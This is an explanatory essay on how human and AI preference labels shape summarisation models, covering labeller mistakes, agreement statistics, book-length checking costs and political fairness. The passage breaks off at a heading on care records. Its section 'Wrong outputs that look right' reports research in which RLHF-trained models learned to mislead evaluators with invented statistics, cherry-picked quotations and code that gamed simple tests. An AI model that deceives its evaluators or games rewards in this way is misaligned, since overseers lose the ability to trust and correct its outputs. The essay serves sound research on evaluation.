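In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to check "hotel highlights", short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description. The workers marked any words that contradicted the description, took it out of context, or added something that wasn't in it. The researchers ran three pilot studies, recruited only people with good records, and paid a bonus for passing two attention checks. Only 24% of the workers passed, although one of the checks was a highlight promising views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

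In-house experts then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. False alarms were more common for longer hotel descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a piece of information marked it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to search the text.

The task may partly explain why these workers marked too many errors while Hosking and colleagues' workers marked too few. People asked to mark passages may feel obliged to mark some, whereas Hosking and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each kind of error.

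A labeller who sees a factual error where there is none may prefer the worse summary. Random false alarms would weaken the labels without favouring any kind of summary, and collecting more labels would help. But if labellers raise false alarms when they can't find matching words in the source, the labels penalise rephrasing, and training on them pushes a summariser back towards copying.

There is a hint of this in the same study. For 120 highlights from an earlier project, the researchers compared automatic measures with the share of people who thought a highlight contained invented information. Counting the words that a highlight shared with the description gave a correlation of 0.63, close to the best method's 0.67. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that word overlap is a good check that takes little computation. The result would also be expected if people were looking for matching words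 themselves.

### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Some apparent oversights are disagreements about the labelling rules. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a news article mentions the six green jackets that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected between 1963 and 1986, and a model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A labeller who knows that Masters winners get a green jacket sees nothing wrong, but one who doesn't know this can't find the claim in the article. If the instructions don't say how much outside knowledge a summary may use, both labellers can defend their answers.

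Ding and colleagues have a separate category for claims that the source supports only in combination with outside knowledge. They have another for sentences with more than one reasonable reading. For example, one summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

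Of 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, about 74% were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, 9% depended on outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% had several readings. An annotator who forbids outside knowledge would therefore find errors in about 24% of sentences, and one who allows it would find them in 15%, even if neither overlooks anything. The difference was larger for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2025. Only 6% of its sentences were clearly unfaithful, but 16% depended on outside knowledge or had several readings.

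*Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) describes a way to label misrepresentations of the source separately from added information. Annotators first marked every summary sentence containing information that they couldn't find in the source or readily infer from it. In a second round, they recorded whether each marked sentence misrepresented the source or added something that an internet search could confirm. Developers can then decide whether to count the additions as errors. A preference label combines the labeller's own view of whether additions are errors with everything else that influenced the choice.

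### Better labellers and closer checks

Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of labellers with training and incentives to be careful, but expertise helps less with subtle errors than with obvious ones. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, experts caught 93% of the easy unfaithful summaries, which all three original annotators had caught, but only 52% of the hard ones. A procedure the researchers call hybrid caught 76% of the hard ones but was less precise.

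Ding and colleagues show how much work reliable labels can take. Their two annotators were graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI and had to pass a quiz on difficult cases before they started. Software highlighted the parts of the source most relevant to each sentence, and a second annotator reviewed every label. Five language models then checked the labels outside the disputed categories, and the annotators looked again wherever a model's output conflicted with a label. Even so, another reader later corrected dozens of mistakes among the 2,044 sentences. That is a small fraction, but few developers could take such care over tens of thousands of preference labels.

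A cheaper option is to have labellers look for specific errors before they choose between summaries. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked errors more closely when people had first gone through a list of error types. Some of that closer match is unavoidable, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. The list may also have made them give more weight to errors they would have noticed anyway.

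Labellers who check each sentence separately cannot average a bad sentence with the rest of the summary, but a sentence can itself contain several claims. Zhang and colleagues compared human labels for sentences with model judgements of each claim. They found that the human labels again matched the average of the claim judgements better than the minimum, for every model and both datasets. They also found sentences that people had labelled faithful despite an unsupported claim. Labelling each claim separately would reduce this problem but take more work.

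Language models could do some of the checking. The best checker that Ding and colleagues tested was GPT-5 with access to the web pages the annotators had used. Excluding disputed sentences, it found 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of those it flagged were unfaithful. Newer models may do better, but a developer who relies on one still needs careful human labels to measure how much it misses.

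### Preference labels from automatic metrics

Another approach is to replace the labellers for this one quality. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, derive preference labels from two automatic metrics. One measures how similar the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies them. The procedure has four steps:

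1. The summariser writes two very similar summaries of a text, for instance the two that it considers most probable.
2. Each metric scores both summaries, and the higher score counts as a vote.
3. If the metrics disagree, the researchers discard the pair. This removed between 27% and 37% of pairs.
4. The summariser trains on the remaining pairs with DPO, the method that learns directly from preference labels.

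Comparing similar summaries is meant to prevent style and coverage from affecting the label. If two summaries differ in only a few words, those words probably determine which one scores higher. Human labellers, however, usually compare summaries that differ in many ways at once.

The table gives the results on Reddit posts according to AlignScore, a separate automatic metric of factual consistency on which higher is better.

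| Model | Before preference training | Trained on human preference labels | Trained on metric-derived labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on human preference labels lowered the AlignScore of all three models. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2020 results, in which labellers rated summarisers trained on their preferences as more accurate than supervised ones. Labellers may have overlooked errors that AlignScore detects, or AlignScore may penalise correct summaries that are fuller or more freely worded. On a second metric, FactCC, human labels lowered the scores of BART and Llama but raised GPT-J's. Nobody in the study checked the summaries by hand, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

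The gains from metric-derived labels are less certain than they look, because AlignScore and one of the training metrics both estimate whether the source implies the summary and so may share blind spots. Requiring two metrics to agree removes errors that only one makes, but not errors they share. Schmidtová and colleagues found that related similarity measures often stayed high when a highlight contained a small unsupported detail, because the topic was still right. Ye and colleagues also had ChatGPT sort the summaries by type of error and found many more correct ones after training, which gives the gains some independent support.

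The gain in consistency seems to come with a loss in overall quality. When ChatGPT compared summaries of 500 Reddit posts for overall quality, it preferred the metric-trained models' summaries to those from models trained on human preferences only 39% to 43% of the time. Ye and colleagues looked at its reasons and found that it favoured more detailed summaries. Their metric-trained models had become more abstract and left out details that they might have got wrong.

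## Summaries that labellers cannot check

Labellers overlook errors even in short texts that they could check in a few minutes. Even a careful labeller can't check a summary of a book or a long report in the time that a developer is likely to pay for. If the labeller doesn't have time to judge two summaries against the source, the preference label records which one looks better to someone who hasn't read the source, rather than which one is better.

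### The cost of a comparison

Suppose labellers read 200 words a minute, and need another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries once they have read the source. If they make k comparisons after each reading, then

```
minutes per comparison = (words in the source / 200) / k + 1.5
```

If a labeller reads 200 words a minute and spends 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries, one comparison per reading takes 4 minutes for a 500-word post and over eight hours for a 100,000-word book. OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons for its 2020 summarisers. At these rates, that many would take about 4,300 hours for 500-word posts and 540,000 hours for books, which is 270 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. With 100 comparisons per reading, each comparison for a book would take 6.5 minutes, but the whole dataset would cover fewer than 650 books, and labellers would have to rely heavily on memory.

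These assumptions are close to what OpenAI later measured. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a book passage of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Labellers who read whole books took over 12 hours per book on average.

Checking a summary takes time even for someone who has already read the source. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. Each person checked five model-written summaries of a book, which GPT-4 had split into about 120 claims in total, and could consult the text throughout. This took about 11 hours per book, or five and a half minutes per claim, including the time to explain each judgement and find quotations, and cost $40 per summary.

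A labeller with ten minutes could read 2,000 words, or 2% of a 100,000-word book. If a single passage disproves a claim, the labeller has about a 2% chance of having read it. If 2% of labellers notice the error, the earlier formula gives the accurate summary a lead of log(1.02/0.98), or 0.04. The 57% preference for longer summaries in the 2020 study corresponds to a lead of 0.28. A summariser trained on such labels would learn far more about length than about faithfulness. Searching the text for a name would help only with claims that a search can settle.

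### Summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues divided the work into pieces small enough for a labeller to check. Their summariser, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, starts from the text of the book and works upwards:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives about 200 passages for an average book.
2. The summariser shortens each passage to at most 128 tokens. It also sees its summaries of the preceding passages, so that it has some idea of the story so far.
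3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the summariser condenses them into one of at most 192 tokens.
4. The program and the summariser repeat this joining and condensing until one summary of the whole book remains, usually after four rounds of summarising in all.

The researchers trained the summariser much as in 2020, on example summaries written by labellers and on the labellers' comparisons of pairs of model-written summaries. The labellers judged each summary only against its immediate input, either a passage of the book or a set of earlier summaries.

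Splitting the work into smaller tasks saved a great deal of time. Reading a book and writing a summary of it took over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. The hours that went into about 100,000 examples and comparisons would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books. A summariser trained only on labels for the opening passages and the one summary that combines them did about as well on whole books as one trained on labels from every level.

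Two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' on a scale from 1 to 7. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model-written summaries were better, so people can judge book summaries fairly consistently once they have read the book. They rated the largest summariser trained on preference labels above one of the same size that only imitated examples. Labels for small pieces had therefore improved summaries of whole books, as judged by people who had read the books. But the models' summaries were still much worse on average than human-written ones. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5.

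Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors accumulate from one level to the next. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the summariser saw only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. Labellers at the next level see the proposal in their input, so under their instructions they should not mark a summary as inaccurate for repeating it.

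Checking a summary only against its immediate input can mislead developers. Suppose each round of summarising distorts 5% of the statements it passes on, and later rounds never correct them. After four rounds, about 81% (0.95⁴) of the statements in the final summary would still be true to the book, but a labeller who compared that summary with its immediate input would find that 95% are accurate.

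A summary can omit something important even when every step is done correctly. A growing resentment between two characters might appear as one small detail in each chapter. Leaving it out is the right decision for every chapter summary, but the final summary then lacks one of the book's main themes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a fundamental limit of dividing up the task.

The researchers would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the corresponding part of the book, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. Instead, labellers judged it against the lower-level summaries, because the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and because checking against the book would have made labelling harder. The method makes some checks easier, since a reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it through the earlier summaries to a passage in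 the book. Readers can't find omissions this way because there is no claim to trace.

### What readers of whole books found

Later models can read a whole book at once, so the text no longer has to be split into small pieces. Kim and colleagues compared five models from early 2024 that read 26 novels in pieces of very different sizes and merged the results where necessary. The table gives the readers' verdicts. Claims not counted in the two middle columns were partly supported or could not be verified.

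| Model | Tokens read at a time | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 52% |

Claude 3 Opus produced the most faithful summaries by a wide margin, but processing more text at a time can't be the whole reason. GPT-4 Turbo processed nearly 50 times as much text at once as GPT-4, and its summaries were no more faithful, although the two models also differ in other ways. Only five of the 130 summaries contained no unfaithful claims.

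Someone who had read only part of the book would have missed many of the errors. One summary said that a dead writer's mother discovers that another character has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts that character. The reader objected that this confrontation never happens, which nobody can establish from a single passage. About half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed took indirect reasoning to disprove, and 37% contradicted something the book states directly.

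Knowing the whole book matters even more for judging coverage. Readers reported that between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries left out key events. At least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the book's ending. Readers of Wu and colleagues' summaries had instead complained of a focus on earlier material, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A labeller who doesn't know how a novel ends can't tell whether a summary gives the ending too much or too little weight.

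These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But the cost of having people check their summaries depends mainly on the length of the book. If errors become rarer, labellers have to read more to find each one.

### Wrong outputs that look right

If labellers reward whatever looks right, a model might also learn to make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using question answering and programming tasks, where they could compare people's judgements with known right answers.

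In the question-answering task, a small Llama 2 model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two assistants' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a different small model when its program passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own.

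New evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, some from before training and some from after, without knowing which was which. For question answering, 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the passage. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it considerably changed the evaluators' judgements.

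| Task and training reward | Rise in outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | All judgements mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The third column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. After training with the first reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, but the average passage takes about 19 minutes to read at 200 words a minute, so they had time for roughly a sixth of it.

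The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with invented statistics or selected quotations. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, which made the error easier to notice. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to come from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Time pressure during labelling doesn't fully explain the problem, because the people whose judgements of arguments trained the first reward model had no time limit.

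The effect may be weaker in summaries, for several reasons. The question-answering model had to defend a choice, so being persuasive could help it, whereas a summariser has no position to argue for. The evaluators judged single outputs as right or wrong, while labellers usually compare two summaries and can use the differences between them as clues. The programming result comes from training that used no human labels. Wu and colleagues trained their summariser on preferences that labellers could check step by step, and people who had read the whole book judged that its summaries improved.

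Two tactics that have misled human evaluators could also work in summaries. One is to choose real quotations that support a false impression, which would pass a quick check against the source. The other is coherence, because a consistent account is more convincing than one that contradicts itself, whether or not either is true. To test for this, researchers could train a summariser on labels from people who had seen only part of each book, then have people who had read the books check the claims in summaries written before and after training. Until such a test shows otherwise, developers have reason to distrust a rise in preference for long-document summaries when the labellers had no time to read the documents.

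### Help from written critiques

One way to make checking easier is to give labellers a list of possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to critique summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrects this to a video game.

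To test the critiques, the researchers asked labellers to list as many faults as they could in summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Some labellers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from a model, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a fault that was hard to detect.

Labellers with critiques found the planted fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. They also found more valid faults per misleading summary (0.96 against 0.62), without a clear rise in the share of invalid ones. They found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries instead of 54%, and gave these summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. If the gain on planted faults carried over to preference labels, the accurate summary's lead under the earlier formula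 would be 0.97 instead of 0.55, so the labels would penalise the error about 1.7 times as heavily.

Finding more faults may not help labellers choose between summaries. Saunders and colleagues first tried an experiment with comparisons, but found it harder to work with. Labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted faults, although they had no time limit and the passages took minutes to read. The models could also detect weaknesses that their critiques didn't mention. When a model was used to pick the better of two summaries, its direct judgement of quality was a better guide than its written critiques, and larger models didn't close this gap.

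For a book, the benefit depends on how easily a labeller can confirm the critique. A labeller can check in a minute that a character is the narrator's sister if the critique cites a page, but has to know the book to judge whether the summary neglects its main theme. One of Kim and colleagues' readers made a similar point about claims about style and intent, for which "an accurate citation would be the whole book". A labeller who can't confirm a critique has to trust it or ignore it, and Saunders and colleagues warn that misleading critiques of good summaries may be indistinguishable from sound critiques of poor ones.

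### A model in place of the labellers

Developers can also have a language model do all the labelling. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this AI feedback as a cheaper complement to human labels, or a replacement where human labels are scarce, costly or inconsistent. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI feedback with human labels on the Reddit posts and summaries from OpenAI's 2020 experiment.

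Their judge was a large version of Google's PaLM 2. Given instructions, a post and two summaries, it first explained which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers then recorded the probabilities that it would answer "1" or "2". Because the order of the summaries affected its answer, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. A label could be 60% for one summary and 40% for the other, and the reward model learned from these percentages. They trained one small summariser this way and another on the original human labels.

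Human evaluators preferred the summariser trained on AI labels to a supervised one 71% of the time, and preferred the one trained on human labels to the supervised one 73% of the time. The difference may be due to chance. When evaluators compared the AI-label and human-label summarisers directly, each won half the time. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

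The judge agreed with the human labels 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in OpenAI's study, but the figures aren't equivalent because the researchers tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are probably easier. The result is good evidence that a model can reproduce human preferences about short posts, but weaker evidence that it can detect what people miss. In some cases, the summariser trained on human labels invented a plausible detail, such as the writer's age, and the one trained on the judge's labels didn't. But when people ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the researchers found no significant difference between the two summarisers.

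AI feedback removes most of the cost of paying people to read, because a model can read a book far faster than a person and reread it for every comparison. But the model may miss errors. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus the full text of seven books and asked it to judge 723 claims that human readers had already labelled. Its F1 score for unfaithful claims was 0.58, which is what a checker would score if it found 58% of the unfaithful claims and was right about 58% of the claims it flagged. It scored zero on claims from its own summaries, but very few of those were unfaithful, so this result is weak evidence. Current models may be much better, but a developer can only find out by paying people who have read the books to check at least a sample of the claims.

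A single judge model can also repeat the same bias in every label, whereas a group of 80 labellers will have different biases, some of which cancel out. Both of Lee and colleagues' trained summarisers wrote longer summaries than the supervised one, so replacing the labellers didn't remove the drift towards length. Agreement with human labels also depended heavily on the judge's size, falling from 78% for the largest PaLM 2 model to 74% for a smaller one and 63% for the smallest, which was also more affected by the order of the summaries.

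Some decisions that researchers once conveyed through training and feedback now depend on the wording of the instructions. More detailed instructions raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.4%, but adding eight worked examples to them lowered it to 69.8%. The researchers could measure these effects only because they had human labels. The instructions also leave the judge to weigh one quality against another. A label of 60% expresses the model's uncertainty about its answer, which may differ from the share of readers who would prefer that summary.

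Lee and colleagues warn that training on AI labels can pass on and amplify the AI judge's biases. For high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, they recommend treating trained human experts' judgement as the standard. Documents in these fields are often long, and an expert's reading time costs more than an ordinary labeller's.

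## Whose judgement the labels carry

A labeller can read the whole source, catch every error and still choose a summary that its eventual readers would reject. Agreement alone doesn't show that labellers are right or that they represent anyone else, though developers often answer doubts about their labels by reporting how often people agreed. Suppose a housing company teaches its labellers that a good summary of a tenancy dispute leaves out any complaint the tenant didn't make in writing. Labellers who learn the rule well will agree almost every time, but they will be wrong whenever a spoken complaint is central to the dispute, and few tenants would choose the same summaries. Labellers who represented tenants and landlords perfectly would disagree as often as tenants and landlords do.

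### How often people agreed

The first two rows of the table come from the 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, and the others from the 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues.

| Who made the choices | Task | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 2019, best of four summaries | about 60% | 25% |
| Researcher and labeller | 2019, best of four summaries | 46% | 25% |
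| Two researchers | 2020, pairs from a small supervised summariser | 73% | 50% |
| Researcher and labeller | 2020, pairs from a small supervised summariser | 77% | 50% |
| Two labellers | 2020, training data | 72% | 50% |
| Researcher and one labeller | 2020, training pairs with several labels | 72% | 50% |
| Researcher and majority of three labellers | 2020, training pairs with several labels | 77% | 50% |

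In 2020, labellers apparently agreed with researchers more often (77%, plus or minus 2 points) than researchers agreed with each other (73%, plus or minus 4 points). The difference may be chance. It could also be real, if each researcher was a little inconsistent and the labellers had learned what the researchers preferred on average.

Researchers agreed with each other less often when the summaries were more alike. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained summariser, and about 80% when one came from a supervised summariser and the other was the reference summary. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can expose a mistake, but it can also persuade someone to give up a reasonable minority view, and the 95% figure doesn't show which happened more often.

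### Random mistakes or a different standard

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose one summary in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability p. Then

```
P(two judges agree)              = p² + (1 − p)²
P(majority of three is right)    = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)
```

An agreement rate of 72% gives a p of about 0.83, meaning each judge would be right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher who is also right 83% of the time in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78% of cases. Stiennon and colleagues found 77%, which closely fits random mistakes around a shared standard.

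However, the calculation does not depend on the shared standard being good. If all the labellers and researchers overvalued long summaries, p would be the probability of picking the summary that ranks higher by this mistaken standard, and every figure would be the same.

The figures also fit a model in which nobody makes mistakes. Suppose 83% of judges, whether labellers or researchers, hold one standard and 17% hold the opposite one. Two judges drawn at random agree if they hold the same standard, which again happens 72% of the time, and a majority of three again agrees with a researcher 78% of the time. Agreement rates therefore can't show whether the judges are all slightly careless or a minority of them consistently applies the opposite standard.

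They do count against a third explanation, that everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. Two judges would then also agree 72% of the time. But the majority of three random votes is as random as a single one, so adding labellers would have left agreement with researchers at 72%.

To separate mistakes from minority tastes, one has to follow the same person across many posts. A careless labeller departs from the majority in no particular direction, while someone who likes short summaries departs from it in the same direction each time. The public data allow this because they include an identifier for each labeller. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) sets out a reanalysis of more than 177,000 of the released comparisons with a separate consistency term for each labeller. In simplified form, the model is

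```
P(labeller w prefers A to B) = σ( c_w · [q(A) − q(B)] )
```

Here q is a summary's quality and c_w is the consistency of labeller w. A labeller with c_w near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a large c_w nearly always picks the better summary. Because c_w is always positive and q is the same for everyone, the model can distinguish careful labellers from careless ones, but it represents differences in taste as carelessness. It could represent tastes only if q varied from person to person.

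The 2019 figures are harder to explain by carelessness alone. If each person picks the favoured summary with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, the researchers' 60% agreement implies that p is about 0.76 for them. The 46% agreement between researchers and labellers then implies that labellers picked the researchers' favourite about 56% of the time. If the labellers were only careless, they would agree with one another 38% of the time, so a higher rate would mean they shared a standard of their own. Their strong preference for copied sentences suggests that many of them did.

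### Researchers as the standard

After that experience, Stiennon and colleagues worked to bring the labellers' judgement closer to their own. They trained new labellers, dismissed the weakest, gave everyone some comparisons from a shared pool, showed people where they had disagreed, and held office hours. Labellers could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room. For each labeller, the researchers set a confidence threshold above which they expected the labeller's choices to match their own 80% of the time, and they used only labels above that threshold when selecting reward models.

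These were sensible ways to stop labellers from taking shortcuts, but they also mean the 77% partly measures how well the training worked. The chat room also makes the labellers' choices less independent, so a majority of three may be weaker evidence than the calculation above assumes.

Testing the finished summariser with the same labellers doesn't check the standard either. Ziegler and colleagues call this test "perilous", because it shows that the model has learned to satisfy the labellers but not that their judgements capture what matters. A summariser trained by the housing company in the earlier example would get a high win rate from the company's labellers.

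OpenAI's caution that its method can't determine how a model should behave therefore matters in practice. In 2020, more labels would have brought the summariser's output closer to the researchers' definition of a good summary, but would not have shown whether readers shared that definition.

### Who the labellers were

Stiennon and colleagues invited their labellers to take an anonymous survey, and 21 of about 80 did. Of those who answered, 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino, and the rest were South African, Serbian, British, Turkish or Indian. About 62% were women, 43% were white and 85% had a university degree. Two thirds were under 40 and none was 60 or over.

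The survey had only 21 respondents, so each one accounts for about five percentage points. Even if four of the 80 labellers had been over 60, a random sample of 21 would have included none of them 29% of the time. The survey was also optional, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Because it was anonymous, researchers can't link the answers to the labels to test whether, for example, American and Filipino labellers preferred different summaries.

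The number of labellers is also a poor guide to their influence, because they contributed very different numbers of labels. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) counts 76 people behind the 64,832 comparisons. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) gives totals for the part of the training data in which both summaries came from supervised models. The top 40 labellers supplied 38,065 of these comparisons, and the top ten supplied 61% of those 38,065 (23,299). Because the reward model learns from labels, the top ten labellers' preferences counted for more in this part of the data than those of the next thirty combined.

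None of this shows that the labels were biased. An American in her twenties may be an excellent judge of a summary of a Reddit post about dating, since many of the site's readers are probably like her. The same 80 people would be a less obvious choice to judge summaries written for pensioners or hospital patients.

### From a 70/30 split to one summary for everyone

Suppose 70% of readers prefer summary A of a post and 30% prefer summary B, and the labellers represent these readers exactly. The ideal summariser raises the 7-to-3 odds to the power 1/β, and 1/β is 20 at the 2020 penalty setting. If the supervised summariser wrote A and B equally often, the ideal one would favour A by more than 20 million to one. Readers who prefer B would almost never get it, even though the labels recorded their preference accurately.

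Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They stress that it can happen even with a perfect reward model, so collecting better labels wouldn't prevent it. Weakening the push towards the majority wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the supervised summariser that training starts from is also biased. With β at 1, the ideal summariser reproduces a 70/30 split only if the supervised one wrote A and B equally often. If the supervised summariser wrote A nine times as often as B, the odds would be 9 × 7/3 = 21 to one in favour of A.

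Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety:

```
reward = r(x, y) − log p_trained(y | x)
```

The ideal summariser then writes each summary with a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). With only A and B to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so it writes A 70% of the time. To apply the idea to ordinary language, Xiao and colleagues had to restrict it to responses that resemble natural text. They measured the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match. With the restricted version, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

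Matching the split isn't obviously better for readers, though. If the summariser always writes A, 70% of readers get the summary they prefer. If it writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, regardless of who is reading, only 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The minority gets its preferred summary 30% of the time instead of never, but the majority loses more in total. To satisfy everyone, the summariser would need information about which summary each reader prefers.

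Whether it is good to magnify a majority also depends on why people disagreed. If the 30% had made mistakes, always writing A would be right because training would have removed their errors, but if they had a different, reasonable preference, training would have removed that instead. As the noise model showed, both cases can produce the same agreement rate, so developers can't tell from that rate alone whether they are removing errors or reasonable preferences.

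Trained models may not reach the ideal. In a small experiment with a reward they could calculate exactly, Ziegler and colleagues found that the trained model was still significantly short of the ideal after two million training attempts, although longer training largely closed the gap. The main 2020 summarisers were trained on one million. But the minority can also lose out when the trained model writes its summaries. For their final tests, Stiennon and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next token, because this gave better summaries. A summariser run this way writes the same summary of a post for every reader, even if training has left a second summary almost as probable.

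### Summaries of political disagreement

OpenAI believed that its researchers could set the standard for this task because "deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward". For tasks with more complex objectives, where people might disagree about what a model should do, it thought that researchers' labels were probably not an appropriate gold standard. It thought that people from affected groups should help to define good behaviour for those tasks and work as labellers. The same advice applies to summaries if judging them is less straightforward than OpenAI thought.

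The premise is plausible for a post about training a puppy. Readers may disagree about length or tone, but few would be wronged by either choice. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the noise in their labels to the comparisons being "quite difficult and subjective".

Political texts are a harder test. Suppose a set of 40 articles about a new law contains 30 in favour and 10 against, and a summary has room for eight points. Equal representation gives each side four points, while proportional representation gives six to supporters and two to opponents. Both summaries can be completely faithful, but the equal one makes the minority view look as common as the majority view, and the proportional one repeats any imbalance in the choice of articles.

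Researchers have used both standards. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), an evaluation of political bias in news summaries, includes one instruction for models to give a balanced representation of different perspectives and another not to "artificially equalise perspectives that are not equally emphasised". The instructions also differ on whether a summary of a one-sided article should mention other views that a reader could infer from it. Labellers trained on different instructions would often choose different summaries, and each could still agree perfectly with colleagues who had the same training.

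Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, asked what readers consider fair. They selected 50 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, with 17 on the Republican side, 17 on the Democratic side and 16 neutral, and 50 #MeToo tweets, half by men and half by women. An algorithm built summaries of 15 tweets each, ranging from balanced to completely one-sided. Six readers, who didn't know who had written the tweets, first listed every distinct opinion in each set. They then rated the fairness of each summary and said whether they were judging by the representation of groups, of opinions, or of both.

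The readers could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but their reasons depended on the context. Sometimes their ratings depended on how balanced the summary was between groups, and sometimes on how well it covered the various opinions. A summary can do well on one standard and badly on the other, for instance if it includes equal numbers of tweets by men and women but all the tweets make the same point.

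Readers also differed on which opinions the tweets contained. One reader's list of 13 opinions about the election included Clinton's disclosure of her assets and the coming battle for Mosul. Another reader's list included Clinton's handling of her emails and Trump's refusal to accept that Obama was born in America, neither of which was on the first list. So even people who agreed that a summary should cover every important opinion might disagree about whether a particular summary did.

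Six people aged 18 to 30 can't represent the public. The study also doesn't show whether readers prefer equal or proportional representation, because the opposing groups were the same size in both sets of tweets and the two standards therefore required the same summary. But the results still show that "be fair to both sides" doesn't define a good political summary.

One alternative to a single summary for everyone is a separate summary for each perspective. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) has models summarise the left's and the right's views of a topic separately, so the two sides don't have to share a fixed amount of space. But someone still has to decide which perspectives deserve a summary. Automatic measures of coverage and faithfulness in that study also correlated only weakly with people's judgements of the summaries.

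### Summaries of care records

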